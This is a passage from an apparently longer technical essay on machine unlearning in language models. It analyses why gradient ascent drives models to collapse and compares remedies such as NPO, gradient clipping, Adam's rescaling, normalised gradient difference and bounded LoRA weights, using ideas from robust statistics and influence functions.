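Wang and colleagues' measurements agree with the cancellation. They mainly measure the dot product of the unlearning loss's gradient with the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. Under GA, these gradients are negatives of each other when both are computed on the forget set, so the product is minus the squared length of GA's gradient. It fell to about $-3.5 \times 10^5$, which implies a length of about 600, large but far below $10^{17}$. In their benchmark runs, they capped the gradient's length at 1, and GA's model utility still fell to zero when the forget set was 5% or 10% of the data.

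The *push* of a forget loss is the size of its gradient on the forgotten token's logit. For GA the push is $1-p$, and for a loss that gives each token a weight $w(p)$ it is $w(p)(1-p)$. The last column of this table uses $w(p) = p$.

| Probability $p$ | $1/p$ | Cross-entropy $-\log p$ | GA's push | Push with weight $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
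| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| $10^{-17}$ | $10^{17}$ | 39 | 1.00 | $10^{-17}$ |

GA has a *persistent push*, which stays away from zero after the token has become improbable. Weighting by $p$ makes the push *redescending*, meaning that it returns to zero as the probability does. Yin and colleagues call a loss "token-saturating" if the push on every answer token is at most some function $\rho(p)$ that falls to zero with $p$, which is the same property. *CE-U* criticises GA for barely pushing on the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability and pushing hardest on those that are already improbable.

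GA can be compared with the $\psi$ functions of robust statistics by treating the negative log-odds of the token as the residual, since it measures how far the model is from predicting the token. GA's push then rises with the residual and levels off, as Huber's $\psi$ does. With weight $p$, the push fades gradually and has no rejection point, so it resembles the Welsch loss more than Tukey's biweight. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on estimating dose–response curves from contaminated data, uses the Welsch loss, for which $\psi(r)$ is proportional to $r\,e^{-\gamma r^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the residuals and $\gamma$ is a constant.

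Wang and colleagues' remedy multiplies each token's loss by a power of $p$. This weight makes a persistent gradient redescend, so that it shrinks toward zero as $p$ does. It would do so whether or not the original gradient exploded, so the remedy does not depend on their explanation.

### Unbounded losses, unbounded gradients and missing minima

Several papers attribute the collapse to an unbounded loss. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that an objective with no lower limit gives no incentive to preserve anything in the original model, and reports gibberish even with a retain term. *BLADE* (2026) and *Unlearners Can Lie* make similar arguments. But a loss can be unbounded while its gradient is bounded, and either can be true with or without a minimum:

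| Forget loss | Lower limit | Push on the forgotten token | Minimum without a retain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ (GA) | none | $1-p$: bounded, persistent | none |
| $p$ | 0 | $p(1-p)$: bounded, redescending | none |
| $-1/p$ | none | $(1-p)/p$: unbounded | none |
| Clamped entropy | 0 | bounded, zero past a threshold | yes |

*BLADE* uses a clamped entropy loss. It penalises a prediction only while its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary, is below a chosen fraction of the maximum. Above that threshold, the gradient is exactly zero.

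The total loss can have a minimum even when the forget loss is unbounded. In the one-token example, $\log p$ had no lower limit, but the total loss always had a minimum because the retain term grew faster. A missing minimum is also not harmful in itself. The loss $p$ never reaches its limit of zero, but the optimiser slows down as it approaches because the push fades. GA keeps pushing even though its loss has no minimum. The $1/p$ argument would hold only if GA used the loss $-1/p$, which nobody proposes.

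*BLADE*'s analysis also shows how much the claim that GA's loss is unbounded depends on the assumptions. It assumes that the logits are bounded, on the grounds that layer normalisation and finite-precision arithmetic keep them so in practice. If every logit stays between $-B$ and $B$, the cross-entropy over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens is at most $2B + \log V$, so GA's loss is bounded too, although the push would persist.

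The gradient on the parameters is a separate matter. With $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, and $e_y$ for the vector with a 1 at the forgotten token and 0 elsewhere,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_y = J^\top (e_y - p)$$

Softmax bounds only the second factor. $J$ depends on the input and the current weights, and it has the same role as the inputs $x_i$ in regression, so an example can still have high leverage.

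*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to this gradient when GA drives the loss towards infinity in a feedforward network. It proves that the logits must then grow without limit. If the activations entering the final layer stay bounded, the weights of that layer diverge. If the activations are unbounded, the layer's gradient diverges along some sequence of steps. Under further conditions, the gradients of earlier layers diverge as well, because backpropagation multiplies them by the growing final weights. A bounded but persistent push can therefore make the parameter gradient explode over time.

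### Where the analogy strains

Every observation in robust statistics attracts the estimate, whereas a forget example repels it, so bounding the push guarantees less. Huber's estimate of location has a breakdown point of 1/2 because no outlier can pull harder than a good observation, and the good observations pull harder as the estimate moves away from them. Under GA, the forget examples also push harder as the model moves away, up to the limit of 1, and the forget loss is concave in the log-odds instead of convex. The influence formula still holds after the change of sign, since its derivation requires only that the gradients balance and a matrix be invertible, but the guarantees that come from convexity no longer apply.

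The outliers also differ from those in statistics, where an observation is suspect because it is far from the rest. A forget example starts out close to the model's predictions, because the model has memorised it, and its residual grows only because training moves the predictions away from it. A large residual is therefore a sign that unlearning has worked. A redescending weight, which statisticians use to screen out errors, here stops the training on examples that the model has already forgotten.

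Unlearning is easier than robust estimation in one respect, because the forget set is known. Nobody has to infer from the data which points are bad, so masking cannot hide them. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* shows that the breakdown point depends on which points count as bad. If a bad point is one unlike the others, redescending estimates of location do not break down even at 99% contamination, while estimates with a nondecreasing $\psi$ break down at 1/2.

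A further difficulty is that the influence function describes a minimum, whereas GA usually stops after a set number of passes, wherever the model happens to be. For a quadratic loss, we can calculate the effect of early stopping directly. After $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, in a direction with curvature $h$, an extra weight $\varepsilon$ on example $i$ has moved the model by

$$-\varepsilon\lambda g_i \cdot \frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}$$

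With positive curvature and small steps, the fraction approaches $1/h$, as in the influence formula. With zero curvature it equals $\eta T$, and with negative curvature it grows exponentially. For 50 steps of size 0.1, it is 0.995 at $h = 1$, 5 at $h = 0$ and 116 at $h = -1$. Where the influence formula gives infinity, stopping early gives a finite number that may be large and depends on the stopping time.

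*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a single ascent step on one example unlearns it when the step size is proportional to that example's weight in the trained solution. An example with zero weight therefore needs no step. Repeated passes of GA have no such natural stopping point.

### Influence estimates in deep networks

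The influence formula also assumes that the loss has a unique minimum with positive curvature in every direction, which is not true of deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested the estimates on image classifiers and other networks. They were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks and often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their quality also depended on the amount of weight decay and the choice of test example. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments, including the metrics and procedures used to validate the estimates.

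Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found a reason for much of the error. They split the gap between an influence estimate and actual retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the estimate describes a change to the trained ones.
- The estimate includes a damping term, which acts as a penalty on moving the weights.
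- The original training usually stopped before it reached a minimum.
- The estimate is linear.
- The program solves the resulting equations only approximately.

The first three caused most of the gap. For most networks, the errors from linearity and approximate solving were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a good answer to a different question, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function*. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) states the objective behind it for a group $S$ of examples:

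$$\frac1N\sum_{v=1}^{N} D\big(h_\theta(x_v),\,h_{\theta_0}(x_v)\big) + \varepsilon\sum_{i\in S} L_i(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's output, $\theta_0$ are the original parameters, $L_i$ is the training loss, and $D$ penalises changes in the outputs. With a negative $\varepsilon$, this is GA on the group $S$, with penalties that keep the outputs and weights near their original values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the same interpretation to language models. When the training loss is cross-entropy, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new predictions from the original ones. Some unlearning methods use this divergence as their retain term, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as the default.

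Influence functions therefore predict retraining badly but can predict the effect of a small dose of regularised GA quite well, which is the best defence against the charge that they are unreliable. But collapse happens at larger doses, and the estimate uses the curvature at $\varepsilon = 0$, before the forget examples have flattened the loss. In the one-token example, a linear estimate from the original model predicts that $z$ will fall by 0.38 at $\lambda = 21.2$, but it actually falls by 21.

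*Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the curvature matrix of a large network can be singular or have negative eigenvalues, which leaves the formula undefined. Researchers usually replace the matrix with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the logits. Cross-entropy on the retain set is convex in the logits, but gradient ascent's forget loss is concave, so the replacement works for $H_r$ but not for $H_f$.

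Recent evidence on influence estimates in language models is mixed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They checked whether three kinds of influence estimate could find those sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method and model size. The influence formula can show which quantities make a forget example dangerous, but it cannot reliably predict how far a given example will move a given language model.

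### Published work on unlearning as estimation

Xie and colleagues come closest to a full statistical treatment. They want to remove outliers or biased data, and they assume access to the trained model, the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. At the trained model, the gradients of the retain and forget losses sum to zero, so the forget gradient shows how far the model is from the retain set's own minimum. Their estimator corrects for this:

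$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \hat\theta_{\text{trained}} + H_r^{-1}\,\nabla L_f^{\text{CE}}(\hat\theta_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $L_f^{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss summed over the forget set, and $H_r$ is the curvature of the summed retain loss. Xie and colleagues note that the correction approximates the influence function of the forget data. Unlike GA, the method computes the forget gradient once, at the trained model, and holds it fixed, so the gradient cannot grow as the weights change.

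For squared loss, the estimator also minimises the negative forget loss plus a penalty on distance from the trained model. The penalty includes the forget set's curvature, which cancels the negative curvature of the ascent and leaves only the retain data's curvature. Xie and colleagues prove that, when the forget set's effect is not too large, no method with the same information has a better worst-case error rate. Even with the best tuning, gradient difference only achieves the error rate of ordinary regression on the small retain sample, so using the trained model and the forget set does not improve its rate.

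They also predicted Yelp ratings from word counts and treated the shortest and longest tenths of the reviews as the forget set. With a tenth of the retain data, their estimator came close to full retraining, while gradient difference had a large error. They leave deep networks for future work.

Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, treat removing a forget set as an M-estimation problem. If the loss is strictly convex and smooth enough, removing $|S|$ of $n$ examples has an effect of order $|S|/n$, and the influence approximation has an error of order $(|S|/n)^2$. The relative error therefore grows in proportion to the size of the forget set. Kleiman and colleagues use the estimates to find examples with so little influence that unlearning can skip them, which cut computing time by up to about half.

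Two other papers take the statistical view without using influence functions. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) treats deletion as a Bayesian problem in which the deleted data enter through their negative expected loss, much as in GA. The solution is exactly the posterior given the retained data, because the negative loss cancels the deleted data's contribution to the full posterior. This works only if the deletion subtracts each example once, but GA subtracts it again on every pass. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) studies how removing samples moves means and maximum-likelihood estimates away from an unwanted distribution while keeping them close to a wanted one.

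As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full analysis of unlearning in terms of breakdown. Yin and colleagues define the redescending push under another name, and Xie and colleagues connect the forget gradient to the influence function, but neither group computes a breakdown point for an unlearning loss. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) extends finite-sample breakdown theory and provides tools for convex M-estimators, a class that excludes gradient ascent.

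## Why the ascent never settles, and what clipping changes

Plain gradient ascent (GA) has no minimum to settle at, so the final model depends on when someone stops the run. Changing the loss so that its gradient shrinks as the model forgets slows the divergence enormously but does not end it. Clipping leaves the loss unchanged and caps the size of each update, which mostly changes how many steps the model takes to collapse.

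### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed the best-known loss with a shrinking push, *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO). They adapted it from Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the one people preferred more likely relative to the other. An unlearning request supplies only answers to avoid, so they dropped the preferred answer from the loss:

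$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a whole forget answer, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model (not the retrained reference), and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight:

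$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[W\,\nabla_\theta \log p\right], \qquad W = \frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta}$$

At the start $p = p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the weight is exactly 1, so NPO's first step is a GA step. The weight then falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely, and it falls sooner for larger $\beta$. When an answer's probability has dropped to $e^{-10}$ of its starting value, or about 1/22,000, the weight is 0.54 for $\beta = 0.1$, 0.013 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.0001 for $\beta = 1$.

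A fall of that size may not mean that the model has thoroughly forgotten a long answer. Spread evenly over 40 tokens, it is a drop of 0.25 per token in log-probability, enough to lower each token's probability from 0.99 to 0.77. Each original token would still be the most likely continuation, but with $\beta = 1$ the training would have almost stopped.

As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes GA. With $R = \log(p/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$, NPO's loss for one answer is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta R})$, which is approximately $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + R$ for small $\beta$. The first term does not depend on the model, and $R$ is GA's loss minus a constant. The weight goes to 1 in the same limit.

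### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues proved how fast the two losses diverge in a simple model, logistic regression with two classes, where the log-odds of a label are the inner product of the input $x$ and the parameters $\theta$. They assumed at least as many parameters as forget examples, linearly independent inputs with lengths between fixed limits, and a starting point of limited size. The inputs must also be nearly orthogonal: for $n$ forget examples, the inner product of any two is at most a constant divided by $n$. After $t$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, the distance travelled is, up to constant factors,

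$$\|X(\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)})\| \;\sim\; \begin{cases} \eta t/\sqrt{n} & \text{for GA} \\[2pt] \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(1 + C\,\eta t/n\right) & \text{for NPO, with } \eta \le 1\end{cases}$$

$X$ is the matrix of forget inputs, so the left-hand side measures how far the log-odds on the forget set have moved. This distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, and to the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO.

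Near-orthogonality allows the proof to treat the examples almost separately, because the combined effect of all the others on an example's log-odds is at most half the effect of its own push. For a single example with an input of length 1, let $s$ be the fall in its log-probability and let $t$ now stand for the number of steps times the step size. Once $p$ is small, GA's push is close to 1, so $ds/dt \approx 1$ and $s$ grows like $t$. Under NPO the weight is then about $2e^{-\beta s}$ (for an example that started with a probability near 1), which gives

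$$\frac{ds}{dt} \approx 2e^{-\beta s} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + 2\beta t)$$

The next table follows such an example from log-odds of 4, a probability of 98%, with no retain term:

| Steps × step size | GA: log-odds | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$: log-odds | NPO, $\beta = 1$: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 | −41 | −20 | −4.2 |
| 1,000 | −941 | −52 | −7.5 |
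| 10,000 | −9,941 | −76 | −9.9 |

The three are indistinguishable at first. By the last row, NPO with $\beta = 1$ has reduced the probability to about 0.005%, and ten times as much training would lower the log-odds by only about another 2.3. But they would keep falling without limit. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they think some divergence is necessary and perhaps unavoidable, since unlearning is supposed to reverse an optimisation. They object only to how fast GA diverges.

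The theorem describes how fast the model moves, but not how much that movement damages predictions on retained data. The damage depends on how much the retained examples overlap with the forget inputs. Both losses change $\theta$ only along combinations of the forget inputs, so a retained example orthogonal to all of them keeps its prediction however long training lasts. If a retained example does overlap with them, GA can shift its log-odds by an amount that grows linearly with the number of steps.

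Zhang and colleagues looked at retained data in a synthetic experiment with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples in 16 dimensions. They drew the two sets from Gaussian clouds, with different centres in one version and the same centre in the other. The labels were mostly ones in the forget set and mostly zeros in the retain set. The model computed 128 fixed random features of each input, and they trained only the weights on those features. The model was small enough that they could also retrain it without the forget examples and measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the retrained model's predictions and the unlearned model's on each set.

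Each method ran for 2,000 steps. With different centres, every method except the one that trained the model to give random labels came within 0.005 of the reference on the forget set in the first 1,200 steps, including GA. But GA could not keep the right predictions on the forget set without ruining the others. Its divergence on the retain set kept growing, even with a retain term and a learning rate chosen to keep it stable for the whole run, whereas NPO with a retain term drifted slowly and then levelled off.

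In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on TOFU, only NPO with a retain term passed the forget-quality test in the 10% task while keeping most of the model's utility. But slow divergence can still do a lot of harm. When Wang and colleagues ran NPO on the same task with Llama-2-7B, $\beta = 0.5$ and a retain term, extraction strength fell from 0.83 to 0.14 on the forget set and from 0.83 to 0.13 on retained data. Model utility fell only from 0.63 to 0.51, so it missed much of the loss.

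### Capping the update

Gradient clipping is a standard precaution in training neural networks. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the program shortens it to that length and keeps its direction:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|g\|}\right)$$

A clipped gradient is zero only where the original gradient is zero, so clipping the full gradient creates no new resting place. With small steps, the model follows the same path as before at a lower speed. In the one-example model, a threshold of 0.1 means that GA needs about ten times as many steps to push the log-odds to −941, but it still gets there. (Clipping random batches can change the path somewhat, because it shortens some batches more than others.)

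Wang and colleagues' capped gradient ascent runs lost all their utility in the 5% and 10% forgetting tasks, even though the loss included a KL retain term. In the 1% task, the same set-up reduced Llama-2-7B's utility from 0.63 to 0.54. Each run made five passes in batches of 16, or roughly 15 steps in the 1% task, 60 in the 5% task and 125 in the 10% task. We would expect longer runs to lose more utility if the cap only slows the ascent, although the larger tasks also had more examples to forget. When Wang and colleagues weighted each token's loss by a power of its probability and changed nothing else, utility was 0.64 in the 5% task and 0.62 in the 10% task.

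Most programs clip the average gradient of a batch, which does little to limit the influence of a single example. Suppose 31 examples in a batch of 32 have gradients of length 1 in the same direction, and the last has a gradient of length 1,000 at right angles to them. The average is 0.97 in the shared direction and 31.25 in the outlier's direction. Clipping the average to length 1 reduces these to 0.03 and nearly 1.00, so the update is almost entirely in the outlier's direction and the other examples lose 97% of their effect. If the program instead clips each example's gradient to length 1 before averaging, the average is 0.97 in the shared direction and 0.03 in the outlier's.

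Clipping each example's gradient therefore bounds its influence on the step, and robust statisticians already knew this method for linear regression. The gradient of a squared error is the residual times the input, $r x$. Clipping it to length at most $k$ is the same as using Schweppe's weights with Huber's $\psi$ and $w(x) = 1/\|x\|$, so it limits the effect of both large residuals and high leverage.

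Clipping each example's gradient takes extra computation, because the program needs a separate gradient for every example. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-100 data set and found that this method beat both ordinary clipping and no clipping, even after they counted the additional time. They also proved that it converges at the best possible rate when gradients occasionally take extreme values. When memory is short, programs often split a batch into smaller pieces, add up their gradients and clip the total. Nobile and Grohs found that clipping each piece's gradient before the addition also improved training, with almost no extra computation.

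These results concern ordinary training, where the loss has a lower limit. Under gradient ascent, clipping each example's gradient prevents any one example from dominating a step, but every example continues to change the model's parameters after the model has forgotten it.

Research on mislabelled training data reached a similar conclusion about ordinary clipping. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) cites a 2020 finding by Menon and colleagues that gradient clipping alone does not make neural networks robust to wrong labels. According to *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024), their reason was that clipping the parameter gradient in a linear model amounts to clipping the logit gradient, and outliers can still affect the fit. Menon and colleagues recommended clipping the gradient on the predicted probability, which makes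 the loss nearly constant for an example that the model considers very unlikely.

The same change would make GA's push redescend. The gradient of $\log p$ on the probability is $1/p$, the factor that Wang and colleagues blamed for the collapse. Capping it at $\tau$ changes the push from $1-p$ to $\min(1, \tau p)(1-p)$:

| Probability $p$ | GA's push | Push capped at 0.5 | Push with $1/p$ capped at 10 |
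|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00001 |

Capping the logit gradient leaves a constant push of 0.5 on a forgotten token, whereas capping $1/p$ has no effect until the token's probability drops below 10%, after which the push fades toward zero.

### Adam's rescaling

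Most unlearning experiments use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, which complicates any statement about the size of a gradient. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and updates the parameter by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes a thousand times larger, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both grow a thousandfold and the step stays the same. A constant gradient moves the parameter by $\eta$ per step, whatever its size.

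Under Adam, capping the gradient's length therefore slows the model even less than it appears to. If every gradient exceeds the cap by about the same factor, clipping changes nothing, and the learning rate alone sets the model's speed. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for Llama-2-7B, so a typical weight could move by at most about 0.0006 over 60 steps, which was enough to destroy the model.

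Adam can also weaken a redescending push. Suppose a parameter's gradient is 1 for 30 steps, then drops to 0.001 and stays there. With the usual settings, Adam's step falls to 6% of its full size 30 steps after the drop and to 0.2% after 90, because $v$, the running average of squared gradients, still reflects the large early gradients. Their effect on $v$ slowly fades, and after 10,000 steps at the lower gradient the step is back to about two-thirds of full size. A short unlearning run would end long before then.

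A retain term also helps, because Adam removes the gradient's overall scale but preserves the balance between its parts. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they varied the weights of the NPO and retain losses, noting that the change would not alter the effective learning rate. In the 10% task, a larger retain weight always raised utility, and it also raised forget quality up to a weight of 2. They suspect that the retain term preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts.

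### Normalised gradient difference

In gradient difference, the forget gradient can grow until it overwhelms the retain gradient. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, prevent this by scaling both to length 1 before subtracting. Their method, NGDiff, updates the model by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$ with

$$g = \frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|} - \frac{g_F}{\|g_F\|}$$

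where $g_R$ and $g_F$ are the gradients of the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the retain and forget sets. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, then

$$g_R^\top g = \|g_R\|(1-c) \ge 0, \qquad g_F^\top g = -\|g_F\|(1-c) \le 0$$

Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, a small enough step lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss. Ordinary gradient difference doesn't guarantee this, because the combined step raises both losses when the gradients have a positive cosine and $g_F$ is much longer than the retain gradient.

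The scaling does not make the forget gradient fade. It works against a redescending weight, because it restores a small forget gradient to length 1. The learning rate supplies the brake instead. Every ten steps, the program measures the retain loss at the current model and a little way along $g$ in both directions, fits a parabola through the three values, and picks the learning rate that minimises it:

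$$\eta^* = \frac{g_R^\top g}{g^\top H_R\, g}$$

where $H_R$ is the curvature of the retain loss. The numerator equals $\|g_R\|(1-c)$, so for a given curvature the steps become shorter as the retain loss approaches a minimum, however much the forget loss could still rise.

Bu and colleagues tested NGDiff on the 10% TOFU task with five models. They measured forgetting and utility by how much the wording of the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. Before unlearning, this overlap was essentially 1.0 on both the forget set and the retained questions. NGDiff reduced it to below 0.05 on the forget set for all five models. On the retained questions, the overlap stayed between 0.72 and 1.00 for four models but fell to 0.43 for Falcon-1B. With equally weighted gradient difference, the overlap on the retained questions fell to between 0.25 and 0.32 for four models, and the fifth, Mistral-7B,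 hardly forgot anything.

Bu and colleagues also tested NGDiff's two parts, normalisation and the automatic learning rate, separately on the small model Phi-1.5. NGDiff kept a utility of 0.61 with a hand-tuned learning rate and 0.75 with the automatic one. The automatic rate did not help the other losses. Gradient difference's utility fell from 0.31 to 0.03, and NPO without a retain term had zero utility with either rate. Normalisation therefore accounts for most of the improvement, at least on this model.

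Bu and colleagues also prove that if a run converges, the final model is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other model does better on one of the two losses without doing worse on the other. This guarantee is weak because, as they acknowledge, a model that remembers both sets perfectly can also be Pareto optimal, and their argument applies to global minima, which training may not reach. A loss with no lower limit may not have a global minimum.

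### Bounded weights

Garg and colleagues limit the values the weights can take instead of how fast they change. They prove that bounding the activations alone is not enough, because the final layer's weights would still diverge. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels* makes the same point about an activation function with a maximum output, because the last layer can still multiply that output by any amount.

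Their method builds on *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction $AB^\top$, the product of two thin matrices. In the feedforward layers, they replace the correction with a bounded function of it, applied to each entry:

$$W_0 + AB^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad W_0 + \sin(\omega AB^\top) \;\text{ or }\; W_0 + \tanh(AB^\top)$$

Garg and colleagues set $\omega$ to 100. The sine keeps every entry of the correction between $-1$ and $1$, whatever the values of $A$ and $B$. This method would not work for training all the weights directly, because passing $W_0$ through a sine would erase what the model had learned. They left the attention layers alone because they found that the feedforward weights and gradients grew much faster.

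The next test used gradient difference to train Phi-1.5 on the 10% TOFU task. With ordinary adapters, the gradient's length rose to about 100,000 within 1,000 steps. With the sine, it stayed between 10 and 100, and the size of the updates levelled off after about 300 steps. The sine version reached a final forget quality of 0.94 and kept model utility at 0.52, its value before unlearning. Ordinary adapters gave a forget quality of about $10^{-15}$ and a utility of 0.28. On Llama-3.1-70B, the sine version reached a forget quality of 0.42 to 0.48, and utility fell by at most 0.02 from its original 0.71.

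These are some of the best results for any method that still uses GA's loss. The experiment also confirms that a bounded push on the logits can produce an exploding gradient on the parameters. But the exploding gradient is probably more a symptom of the runaway than its cause, because the runs used AdamW, which largely cancels growth in the gradient's length, so the steps would not have grown in proportion.

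It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the bound. An entry of size 1 is far larger than a typical weight in a language model, which is a few hundredths, so corrections well within the limit could still wreck the network. The sine and tanh also treat a growing correction differently. The tanh flattens out, so the gradient on $A$ and $B$ fades, while the sine turns back and can oscillate forever. Yet the sine did better, with a forget quality of 0.94 against 0.34 for the tanh. Bounding the weights isn't necessary either. In the same comparison, a loss that maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set reached a forget quality of 0.79 and a utility of 0.52 with ordinary adapters.

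The results were more mixed on MUSE's news articles with Llama-2-7B. The model stayed usable, but its score for knowledge of the forget set fell from 63.9 to 5.2, far below the retrained reference's 33.1, so it lost more of that knowledge than retraining would have removed. Its score for retained knowledge also fell by about a quarter, from 55.2 to 42.1.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether an explicit penalty on the weights would work as well. In a linear model, a penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, where $\theta_0$ denotes the original parameters, would at least give GA a point where it can settle. The penalty's pull toward $\theta_0$ grows with distance, while the average gradient of the forget examples cannot exceed the length of the longest input, so the two must balance within $\max_i\|x_i\|/\mu$ of $\theta_0$. A deep network has no such guarantee, because the gradient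 can grow with the weights.

### A single step of the right size

GA's direction can be exactly right even though repeating it is harmful. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* proves this for linear classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The proof uses a known result about training such models with a logistic or exponential loss. Once the model fits the data well enough, further training turns its parameters towards a solution of the *maximum-margin* problem, which asks for the smallest parameters that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. For a linear model with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the solution has the form

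$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Each training example contributes one term to the trained model's parameters. The gradient of the loss on example $l$ is a multiple of $y_l x_l$, so an ascent step of the right size subtracts $\lambda_l y_l x_l$ and removes that example's contribution exactly. The remaining parameters are a combination of the retained examples alone, as they would be after retraining. A single step can also remove several examples by subtracting each one's term with its own coefficient.

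The remaining $\lambda_i$ must also be nearly right for the smaller data set, and proving this requires nearly orthogonal inputs, as Zhang and colleagues' theorem did. In a ReLU network, even a small change in the weights can also switch some units on or off for retained examples, but the proof shows that a slight correction to the weights would restore the original pattern of active units. The unlearned network's weights therefore point in almost the same direction as those of a network that nearly solves the maximum-margin problem for the retained data. For data from two well-behaved Gaussian clusters, the unlearned network also classifies new points about as well as the original.

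The step size has to be close to its theoretical value. In a test with ten training points in 1,000 dimensions, much shorter or longer steps gave a worse approximation to a solution for the retained data. Finding the theoretical value requires $\lambda_l$, which nobody knows for a language model. The orthogonality condition is also very strict. For a network with 1,000 hidden units and 4,000 training examples, the number in TOFU, it limits the inner product of any two inputs of length about 1 to $6 \times 10^{-10}$. TOFU's questions about authors are written in similar English, so their inner products are far above this limit.

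The linear case shows how this result fits with the collapse of ordinary GA. If the inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, every $\lambda_i$ is 1 and every example has a margin of 1. The right step takes the forgotten example's margin to 0, where the model gives each label a probability of 50%. A second subtraction of the same size takes the margin to −1, and the model then gives the wrong label the probability it originally gave the right one. GA's second step would be even larger, because the gradient grows as the right label's probability falls. The retained examples' margins don't change as long as the inputs are orthogonal. But if a retained example with the same label has an inner product of 0.01 with the forgotten one, every subtraction lowers its margin by 0.01, and about a hundred subtractions reduce it to 0.

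## How few forget examples can break a model

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad observations that can move it arbitrarily far. Unlearning needs a slightly different definition, because some parameters can run off to infinity without doing any harm. The log-odds of a forgotten answer may fall forever while every retained answer stays as likely as before. A more useful measure is the smallest number of forget examples that can make the retain loss unbounded:

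$$m^* = \min\Big\{m : \sup_{|F|=m} L_r(\hat\theta_F) = \infty\Big\}$$

Here $F$ is a forget set of $m$ examples with any inputs, and $\hat\theta_F$ is the model that unlearning produces from it. If training doesn't converge, $L_r(\hat\theta_F)$ is the limit of the retain loss as training continues. Nobody appears to have published this number for an unlearning loss, but we can calculate it for small models. For gradient ascent (GA) with a retain term, it is 1. For Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), no number of examples can break the model, provided that training never raises the total loss.

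### Breakdown with one parameter

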